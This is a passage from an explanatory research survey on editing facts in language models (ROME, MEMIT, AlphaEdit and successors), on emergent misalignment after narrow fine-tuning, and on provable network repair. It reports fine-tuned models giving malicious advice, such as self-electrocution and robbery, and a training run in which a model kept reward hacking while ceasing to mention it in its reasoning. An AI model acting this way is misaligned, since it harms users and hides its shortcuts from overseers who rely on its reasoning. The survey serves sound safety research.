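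"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes an experiment, called causal tracing, that was used to choose where to edit. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a factual prompt and recorded its internal states. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one of the recorded states to see whether the right answer returned. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from feed-forward networks and little from attention. This is good evidence that feed-forward networks in the middle layers help to recall facts. But the best single state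 accounts for less than half of the effect, so saying that a fact is stored in one matrix is only an approximation.

### The ROME formula

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), writes one new key and value into one matrix, W. The key, k*, is the average of the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token when the subject is placed after each of 50 short random texts. The value, v*, is found by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the vector replaces the layer's output. The search also discourages changes to how the model completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

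ROME then looks for a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk* = v* and disturbs the other facts as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the other keys and the columns of V their values. ROME minimises ‖ŴK − V‖², the total squared error on the old pairs, subject to Ŵk* = v*. The solution takes four steps:

- Assume that W was already the best fit to the old pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
- Add the new requirement with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ. The best fit now satisfies ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ.
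- Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ. This gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
- Substitute this into Ŵk* = v* to get Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The change to the matrix is therefore

(v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The weight change is an outer product of two vectors, the simplest kind of low-rank update. The vector v* − Wk* is the change needed in the output, and C⁻¹k* determines how much of that change applies to each key. Because C summarises all the other keys, the method doesn't need a list of the facts to preserve. Meng and colleagues estimate C once, from a sample of Wikipedia text.

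In the model with two weights, the weights (2, 3) form a matrix with one row, and the formula gives the edit that lowers the output on k* = (1, 0) from 2 to 1. If the other keys are (0, 1) and (1, 1), C has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), C⁻¹k* is (2, −1) and the denominator is 2. The change is −1 × (2, −1)/2 = (−1, 0.5), which gives the weights (1, 3.5). The output on each of the other two keys changes by 0.5, so the total squared disturbance is 0.5, the minimum for any edit that meets the target.

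ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022), inserts thousands at once and spreads the changes over several layers, often layers 4 to 8 in Llama3-8B. For each fact, MEMIT computes the internal state that the last of these layers should produce. With five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the required change, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. This keeps the change to any one matrix small.

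Within each layer, MEMIT balances the errors on new facts against the errors on old ones. If K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the required changes in their values, and K₀ holds a sample of old keys, the update is RK₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. A larger λ protects the old facts more but makes the update fit the new ones less closely.

### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, to test edits for reliability, generalisation and locality. An edit is reliable if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it generalises if the same holds when the question is reworded. It is local if the model still gives the old answer a higher probability when asked about similar subjects for which that answer is right, such as other buildings in Seattle.

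After ROME edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reliability was 99.9 per cent and generalisation 99.1 per cent. Locality was 78.9 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer was just as reliable but reduced locality to 10.3 per cent, because the model usually gave the new answer for similar subjects too. In one example, researchers used ROME and MEND separately to make GPT-2 XL say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. MEND, which like BiasEdit trains a second network to calculate the edit, also made the model say that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in medicine. After the ROME edit, the model still said Millikan worked in astronomy, which was its original mistake.

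An edit can get a good locality score and still do a lot of damage, partly because the score depends on which questions are asked. The older zsRE dataset tests locality with facts picked from a very wide range. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 per cent on it before editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent after editing by seven methods, including some that did badly on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues concluded that this score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage".

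CounterFact's questions are harder, but the test compares the probabilities of only two answers. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" falls from 60 per cent to 0.2 per cent while that of "Paris" is 0.1 per cent. The model passes because "Seattle" is still the more likely of the two, although it now almost always gives some other answer. The test also does not measure the quality of longer text. When 15 volunteers compared passages, they found those from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than those from models edited with a cautious form of fine-tuning, a difference that did not show up in the automatic scores.

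Locality tests also don't check an edit's ripple effects, the changes it should cause in related facts. On a 2023 benchmark of these effects, prominent editing methods failed to update related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edit made with ROME does not even carry over reliably when the sentence is reversed. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

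The formula helps explain this because a ROME edit changes the output for any other key k in proportion to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. This value depends on how the two keys lie relative to each other, not on what follows logically from the new fact. An edit can therefore fail to change a fact that depends on the new one and still disturb an unrelated fact.

### Why edited models collapse

In 2024, Yang, Sun and colleagues reported in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single ROME edit could make a model such as GPT-J fail at tasks unrelated to the edited fact. A follow-up, *The Fall of ROME*, traced the problem to the denominator of the formula. The software used the averaged key in one part of the calculation and the key of the subject with no text before it in another. The two keys are normally similar, but when the subject is the first token in the text, they can differ so much that the denominator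 is close to zero and the update becomes very large.

In the two-weight example, suppose the software calculates C⁻¹k* from (1, 0), which gives (2, −1), but uses (0.5, 0.9) as the key in the denominator. The denominator falls from 2 to 0.1, so the same change of −1 in the output requires an update of (−20, 10), and the output on (0, 1) rises from 3 to 13. Using the same kind of key throughout prevented these collapses.

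That repair does not help with damage that builds up over many edits. Gu, Xu and colleagues, in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks, including reasoning and question answering. General ability often fell considerably, which they attributed to excessive changes to the weights. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the parts of an update that change a weight most relative to its size. It reduced the harm in their tests, but when Liu, Liu and Li compared methods in *BetaEdit* (2026), models edited with RECT scored zero on every measure after 5,000 edits.

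### Null-space editing

ROME and MEMIT try to keep the disturbance to old facts small, while *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to eliminate it. If the columns of K₀ are the keys to preserve, AlphaEdit allows only updates Δ to the weights W for which ΔK₀ = 0. Then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output on those keys stays exactly the same. Such updates are said to lie in the (left) null space of K₀.

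Suppose (1, 1) is the only key whose output must be preserved in the two-weight model. An update (a, b) changes that output by a + b, so only multiples of (1, −1) are allowed. The update (−1, 1) meets the target and gives the weights (1, 4), but it also raises the output on (0, 1), which was not among the keys to preserve. Adding (0, 1) to those keys would leave (0, 0) as the only permitted update.

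For a real model, Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. They find the directions in which K₀K₀ᵀ has an eigenvalue of zero, where no preserved key has any component, and combine them into a projection matrix P. Multiplying an update by P removes any part of it that lies outside these directions. AlphaEdit then chooses the update of the form ΔP that best fits the new facts, with penalties for large updates and for disturbing earlier edits.

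Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, using both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a method designed to leave old facts alone. They measured reliability, which is how often the edits took effect, and locality, which is accuracy on the facts most like the edited ones. AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent for reliability and 67.9 per cent for locality, compared with 65.7 and 51.6 per cent for MEMIT. This is a large improvement, but AlphaEdit's locality was still more than 21 points below the unedited model's 89.5 per cent.

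Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, Llama3-8B's scores for reliability, generalisation and locality were all between 49 and 50 per cent. Random guessing between two answers would score about 50, so the locality score does not mean that half of the neighbouring facts survived. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1.

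The exact number of edits at which a model breaks down is uncertain. Suresh and Hariharan found that GPT-J's reliability fell to 48 per cent at 5,000 edits but was back at 98 per cent at 10,000, and they could not tell whether the recovery was real. Liu, Liu and Li used a stricter score, made the edits one at a time and measured 95.9 per cent at 5,000, which suggests a fault in the lower figure. Suresh and Hariharan also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when the probability scores were still excellent. They could not establish whether the editing or the published software was responsible.

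How well the method works also depends on the model's design. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, but it changed hardly any facts in Phi-3 and reached only 45 per cent reliability in Gemma 2. Gemma 2 has an extra step that rescales the output of the feed-forward network, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this distorts the calculated update.

### Why the guarantee leaks

In practice, K₀ has no useful null space. The keys in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, have 18,944 components, and 100,000 varied keys will normally span all 18,944 dimensions, so any nonzero update changes the output for at least some of them. AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues as zero (Fang and colleagues set the limit at 0.01), and every edit slightly changes the output on the keys it is supposed to preserve.

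Suppose, for example, that the preserved keys are (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). They point in nearly the same direction, so the smaller eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is only about 0.003. An editor that treats this eigenvalue as zero will allow the update (−1, 1.05), which changes the two preserved outputs by about 0.05 each, in opposite directions. After 20 such edits, the error in each output is about 1.

Liu, Liu and Li measured this leakage as the total change in the layer's output on the sampled keys, ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where V₀ holds the original values. The leakage grew steadily over 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, and AlphaEdit often leaked more than MEMIT, which does not guarantee exact preservation. Their method, BetaEdit, published in May 2026, restores MEMIT's penalty for changing the outputs for old keys, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected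 set and recalculates the projection matrix every 1,000 edits.

Protecting earlier edits also preserved general ability. Liu, Liu and Li prove that this protection makes the total change to the weights smaller, provided that successive edits do not change the weights in opposing directions. Without the protection, overlapping edits keep adding to one another. The theorem concerns the size of the weight change, so it does not limit how much any particular answer can change.

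The researchers tested BetaEdit on three models with up to 10,000 edits, made one at a time. Their scoring is stricter than CounterFact's usual test because the correct answer must be the model's first choice, so a broken model scores 0 instead of 50. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, BetaEdit's reliability was 73.2 per cent, and every other method scored zero. The model's MMLU score was 57.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when the researchers left out either of BetaEdit's two changes. BetaEdit's advantage in reliability was much smaller on GPT-J, where it reached 86.0 per cent and AlphaEdit 82.6.

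BetaEdit kept Llama3-8B working but damaged its other knowledge. On CounterFact, the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts (locality) fell by about half, from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent. The method also relies on each edit having its own subject. When the researchers instead attached edits to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", all three models collapsed within 2,000 edits, even with earlier edits protected.

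### Editing where the loss is flat

AlphaEdit and BetaEdit protect a layer's output even from changes that would not affect the model's answers. Suppose a later step in the two-weight model lowers every output above 4 to 4. The output on (1, 1) could then rise from 5 to 6 without changing the model's answer, but AlphaEdit would still prevent it.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, February 2026) instead protects the model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a set of reference texts. Near a minimum, a small change d to the weights raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a large network, the loss rises steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in many others. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts, but at each step it removes the part of the weight change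 that lies in the steep directions.

Developers rarely train large models to a minimum of the loss, so the formula does not strictly apply. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure the change in loss with a Bregman divergence, which ignores the loss's initial slope. This replaces H with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Even for one layer, this matrix is too large to store, so CrispEdit approximates it with two much smaller ones. The researchers prove that, within one layer, any update in AlphaEdit's exact null space is also flat by their measure. Some flat updates lie outside that null space, so CrispEdit has more room to make an edit.

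They first tested the idea on a network small enough for exact calculation, which they trained to read handwritten digits and then retrained to recognise clothing. Restricting the retraining to flat directions preserved more of the network's ability to read digits than a method based on layer inputs did. The approximation, which needs less computation, did nearly as well as the exact calculation.

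In their main experiment, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. They let the edited model write its answers freely and had another language model judge them. Many earlier studies had instead given the edited model the correct preceding words while scoring each word of its answer. The table gives the results for zsRE, in per cent. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

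| Method | Reliability, with question-answering context | Reliability, question alone | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit took about four minutes once its curvature measurements were prepared, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours. A single benchmark can be misleading. In the fine-tuning row, the model's MMLU score barely changed, but its scores on the other two tests each fell by about a third.

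CrispEdit was not the best editor in every test. On a dataset of recent Wikipedia changes, AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 73.9 per cent of questions asked on their own and CrispEdit to 28.4 per cent, although AlphaEdit did more damage to general ability. Ikram and colleagues correctly report that CrispEdit's average loss of ability was below 1 per cent, but that average combines larger gains and losses. In the zsRE experiment, a gain of 2.5 points in mathematics offset most of a 3-point loss on science questions. They did not report how many individual answers changed.

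### Longer texts

Much of what people want to teach a model does not fit into a subject and an answer. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) edits whole passages. Methods of this kind divide a passage into pieces and make an edit at the end of each. ManiEdit chooses the dividing points by the size of kᵀΣ⁻¹k, where k is the key and Σ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. This expression has the same form as the denominator in ROME. The smallest disturbance an edit can cause is the squared size of the required change divided by this number, so an unusual key, for which the number is large, can be edited with less disturbance.

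ManiEdit protects the model's original knowledge by penalising disturbance to it, much as MEMIT does, and uses a null-space method only to protect earlier edits. The null-space protection is also approximate. It reduced a typical edit's effect on the keys of all earlier edits combined from about nine times its effect on its own keys to about 0.3 times.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues made 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one passage at a time, and tested its general ability after every 100. With ManiEdit, the model's scores stayed within 1 to 2 points of the original's on three tasks: judging a sentence's sentiment, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether two sentences mean the same thing. With two other methods, AnyEdit and RECT, scores fell almost to zero within 100 edits, and with MOSE they did so by 500. Guessing would get about half the sentiment questions right, so scores near zero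 suggest that the models had stopped producing usable answers.

The results in the paper's appendix are less favourable to ManiEdit. After the same 500 edits, the model's MMLU score had fallen from 70.4 to 64.9 per cent. Its score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another had fallen from 82.8 to 77.4 per cent, though its score on a similar test rose slightly. A loss of more than 5 points is mild compared with a collapse, but a developer would not normally accept it in exchange for 500 corrections.

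Storing the new information outside the base model's weights avoids this kind of damage. One method, GRACE, keeps a table of edits and replaces a layer's output when the input matches an entry. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared it with ManiEdit on Llama3-8B-Instruct. In one test, when they asked the original question, GRACE's output overlapped more with the reference text, scoring 52.6 against ManiEdit's 30.0. When they reworded the question, GRACE scored 21.1 and ManiEdit 35.3. Because GRACE rarely changes the model's output, it protects other behaviour but often misses questions to which the edit should apply.

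### Behaviour outside the tests

An exact null-space edit would protect more than the sampled keys, because an update that has no effect on two keys also has no effect on any weighted sum of them. But the guarantee would cover only one layer's output. A new prompt can also produce a key with a component that no sampled key had, and the edit can change the layer's output for that component. CrispEdit has a similar limit. Its curvature measurement describes how small weight changes affect the average loss on the reference texts, so the model's output on a rare kind of input can change a great deal with little effect on the average.

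Benchmarks have to check the rest of the model's behaviour, but they detect only the kinds of damage that someone thought to test for. Suresh and Hariharan added XSTest, which Fang and colleagues had not used. It checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B's score held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, although none of the edits concerned safety.

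## Why can narrow training change behaviour in unrelated situations?

Fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on subjects that its training examples never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developers or the interests of its users. Betley and colleagues published a later account in *Nature* in January 2026.

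### Bad examples and good ones

To show that the bad answers cause the effect, researchers also train a copy of the model on similar questions with good answers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues did this with two open models in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), using Betley and colleagues' insecure code and three sets of subtly harmful advice. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers counted coherent answers as misaligned if they scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

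| Subject of training | Good answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Bad answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Bad answers, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Medicine | 0.0 | 19.8 | 35.4 |
| Law | 0.3 | 25.3 | 40.8 |
| Security | 0.1 | 26.3 | 40.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller model's rate was 0.08 per cent. Training on good advice hardly changed it, so the cause was the content of the answers rather than fine-tuning itself.

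*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same contrast in GPT-4o. The researchers trained the model on sets of correct or incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. Every incorrect set caused broad misalignment, and no correct set did. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder to catch by reading the training data.

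The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They expressed each change as a share of the possible increase, so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent counts as 0.5. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the effect had no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because it has an unusual design, in which the fine-tuning method left many of the components that move information between positions untouched. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

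The usual test questions can miss the effect altogether. Domingues and colleagues found that, averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions but increased discrimination by 0.18. In 68 per cent of the pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of these differences could come from chance in training.

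### A rank-one change is enough

The change to the weights can be very simple. Engineers often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a low-rank update to some of its matrices. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rank-one update can be enough to produce the effect. It also reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, whereas Betley and colleagues had found it much weaker in small models than in GPT-4o.

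A rank-one update to a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, the same form as a ROME edit. In a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, the 8,000 numbers in those vectors determine how all 16 million weights change. The update affects the layer's output for every input that has a component along one direction, and many unrelated prompts may produce such inputs. Limiting the rank of an update therefore does not limit how widely behaviour changes, so a proof that a fine-tuner made only a low-rank change does not show that the change in behaviour was narrow.

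### A direction for bad character

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a malicious one. Wang and colleagues looked for this character in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its internal state while it ran.

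Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment, and the strongest represented a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment by about 85 per cent with such steering. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

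*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

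Steering in both directions is good evidence that these features help to cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that every case works this way. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has stable internal signatures, and found that the effect depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data.

A related explanation is that the model learns from what the examples imply about intent. An assistant that gives dangerous medical advice unprompted is probably malicious or careless, whereas one that was told to give it may just be obedient. Kaczér and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, a method based on a similar idea. They placed the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" before the bad medical advice during training and left it out afterwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the misalignment rate on unrelated questions from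 19.8 to 9.8 per cent, although the model learned to give bad medical advice just as well. The answers in the training data were the same with and without the instruction, so their context must affect how much the training changes behaviour in unrelated situations.

If fine-tuning erases a model's earlier safety training, that can explain at most part of emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests as in one that had.

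### A general solution is easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more generally, but only if training adds a penalty for changing its other outputs. General misalignment fitted the training data better than the narrow solution, survived random disturbances better, and needed a smaller change to the weights. The paper cites a survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

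The two-weight model can show why a smaller change to the weights may affect more questions. In this example, the output measures how harmful an answer is. The first input represents a request for advice of any kind, and the second represents medicine. A medical question is (2, 1), a question about money is (2, 0), and both weights start at 0. An attacker wants an output of 1 on the medical question. One training step with a learning rate of 0.2 gives the weights (0.4, 0.2), which produce exactly that output but also raise the output on the money question to 0.8. The weights (0, 1) would meet the target and leave the money question at 0, but they are more than twice as far from the starting point, and nothing in ordinary training favours them.

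In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This supports Soligo and colleagues' account, though a search over a few schedules could easily miss a narrow solution.

### Entangled representations

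The leak in the two-weight example occurs because the medical and money questions share an input. If a real model represents unrelated prompts in overlapping ways, a change made for one will affect the others, as with the overlapping biases in debiasing research. Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted a model's internal states on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the two shifts. The model's internal states on the test questions before fine-tuning also helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards, so some of the pattern of damage was already present in the base model.

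These explanations may describe one process at different levels. A malicious character could be a direction that many prompts share, and using that direction could be the easiest way to fit bad examples. It is not yet clear how much each explanation contributes. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the explanations on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has compared them directly.

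### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Training can also improve the measure it targets while making closely related behaviour worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October 2026 account of how it trained its new model, gives an example involving reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and they often mention such shortcuts openly. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well.

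Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who looked only at the model's reasoning would have concluded that it had become more honest.

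In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and only the first reduces its reward on the task. Google analysed a single small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but it cites the run as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

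### Ways to confine fine-tuning

Engineers can add a term to the training objective that discourages unwanted changes. The commonest is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the fine-tuned model gives each possible next token i the probability pᵢ and the base model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Suppose the base model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. A fine-tuned model with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. If its probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04 with natural logarithms. At 0.5 and 0.5 it is about 0.51, so the divergence grows faster than the change in probability. Training minimises the error on the new examples plus λD, where D is the divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

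An important change can still produce only a small divergence. If the probability of a dangerous answer rises from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, the divergence is about 0.036, which is less than when the probability of "yes" falls from 90 per cent to 80 per cent.

Engineers can calculate D on separate reference prompts, where the model should behave as before, or on the new training examples. Using the training examples requires no extra data, but it penalises the model for learning the target behaviour.

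Another way to confine the effects of fine-tuning is to mix ordinary examples of good behaviour into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues first chose these examples at random, then tried to select the most useful ones. They scored each candidate answer by how much less probable it was under several deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned model, and preferred answers with high scores. They removed refusals, which were common among the highest-scoring answers, because they made the fine-tuned model less coherent.

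In preventive steering, Kaczér and colleagues added an "evil" direction to the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning and stopped adding it afterwards. To find this direction, they had the model answer questions under an "evil" instruction and under a "helpful" one, then subtracted the average "helpful" internal state from the average "evil" one. Because the steering already produces the bad character, the training examples do less to push the weights towards producing it.

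### What each method costs

The next table shows how Kaczér and colleagues' methods performed, in per cent. The first two columns come from training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, which stands in for any target that differs from the model's usual behaviour. The third comes from teaching a model algebra with the meanings of the arithmetic signs swapped. The fourth comes from improving a smaller model's school mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them.

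| Method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Bad medical answers (the target) | Swapped algebra | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8 | 51.7 | 37.7 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty on training data | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 87.7 |
| Preventive steering | 0.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 52.5 | 38.4 | 91.0 |
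| 5% ordinary data, random | 4.4 | 52.0 | 38.2 | 91.3 |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.5 | 52.4 | 38.5 | not reported |

The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment, but the model learned none of the swapped algebra. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the model scored 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 per cent without it. Preventive steering gave the lowest misalignment rate of the fine-tuned models in the table, but it left the smaller model worse at mathematics than before training. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B, it also almost completely prevented the model from learning the target behaviour, reducing bad medical answers from 64.3 to 3.2 per cent.

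Selected ordinary data gave the best compromise in the smaller model but was less effective in the larger one, where 7.9 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned after medical training. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods in 2025 and reached a different ranking. They found that mixing in examples of aligned behaviour did not prevent misalignment, while a simple KL penalty on those examples outperformed more sophisticated methods. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Azarbal and colleagues applied the penalty to separate reference data, whereas Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the bad examples, where it directly opposes the target. Azarbal and colleagues still found a consistent trade-off between learning new abilities and staying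 aligned.

Ordinary data can also repair a model after the damage. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But quick recoveries need careful checking. *An Emergent Mirage* also reports that misalignment disappeared after a few good examples, but traces most of this to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once this difference was removed, the same models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

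### Prompts unlike the reference set

A KL penalty on reference prompts adds up the changes on those prompts. The objective contains no term for any other prompt, so two fine-tuned models can have the same penalty and still answer those other prompts differently. In the two-weight example, an engineer who uses the money question (2, 0) as a reference prompt can push training towards the weights (0, 1), which leave that question's output at 0. But a question about diet, which is partly medical, might be (2, 0.5), and its output would rise from 0 to 0.5. Adding the diet question to the reference set would protect it, but would make the target impossible to reach exactly.

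In practice, protection often extends beyond the reference set because a model handles similar prompts in similar ways, but engineers cannot assume that it extends to unusual prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that after some common remedies for emergent misalignment, models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues from the training context. The protection can also be temporary. Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to teach a model narrow misalignment, but the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

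## Can mathematics guarantee that a repair leaves other behaviour alone?

Mathematics can guarantee that a repair preserves other behaviour, but usually only on inputs that someone has listed or described precisely. Provable repair starts with a network and a specification of the outputs allowed on certain inputs. The task is to find a new network that provably meets the specification and differs as little as possible from the old one. Much of the research concerns small networks whose mistakes could be dangerous, such as those built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

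A repair method may offer any of three guarantees:

- **Correction:** the new network gives an allowed output on every faulty input in the specification.
- **Minimality:** no smaller change would work, by some stated measure of size.
- **Preservation:** outputs on stated other inputs stay the same, or within a stated tolerance.

Researchers often look for the smallest change to the weights instead of guaranteeing that other behaviour is preserved, reasoning that a small change is less likely to do damage elsewhere. Experiments show that this reasoning can fail badly.

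### A repair worked by hand

Several repair methods use linear programming, which finds the smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve very large linear programs efficiently.

As the earlier table showed, an engineer cannot make the model with weights (2, 3) give 1 on (1, 0) and keep its outputs of 3 on (0, 1) and 5 on (1, 1). A linear program can prove this. If d1 and d2 are the changes to the weights, and the first output may be 1 or lower, the requirements are:

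- d1 ≤ −1
- d2 = 0
- d1 + d2 = 0

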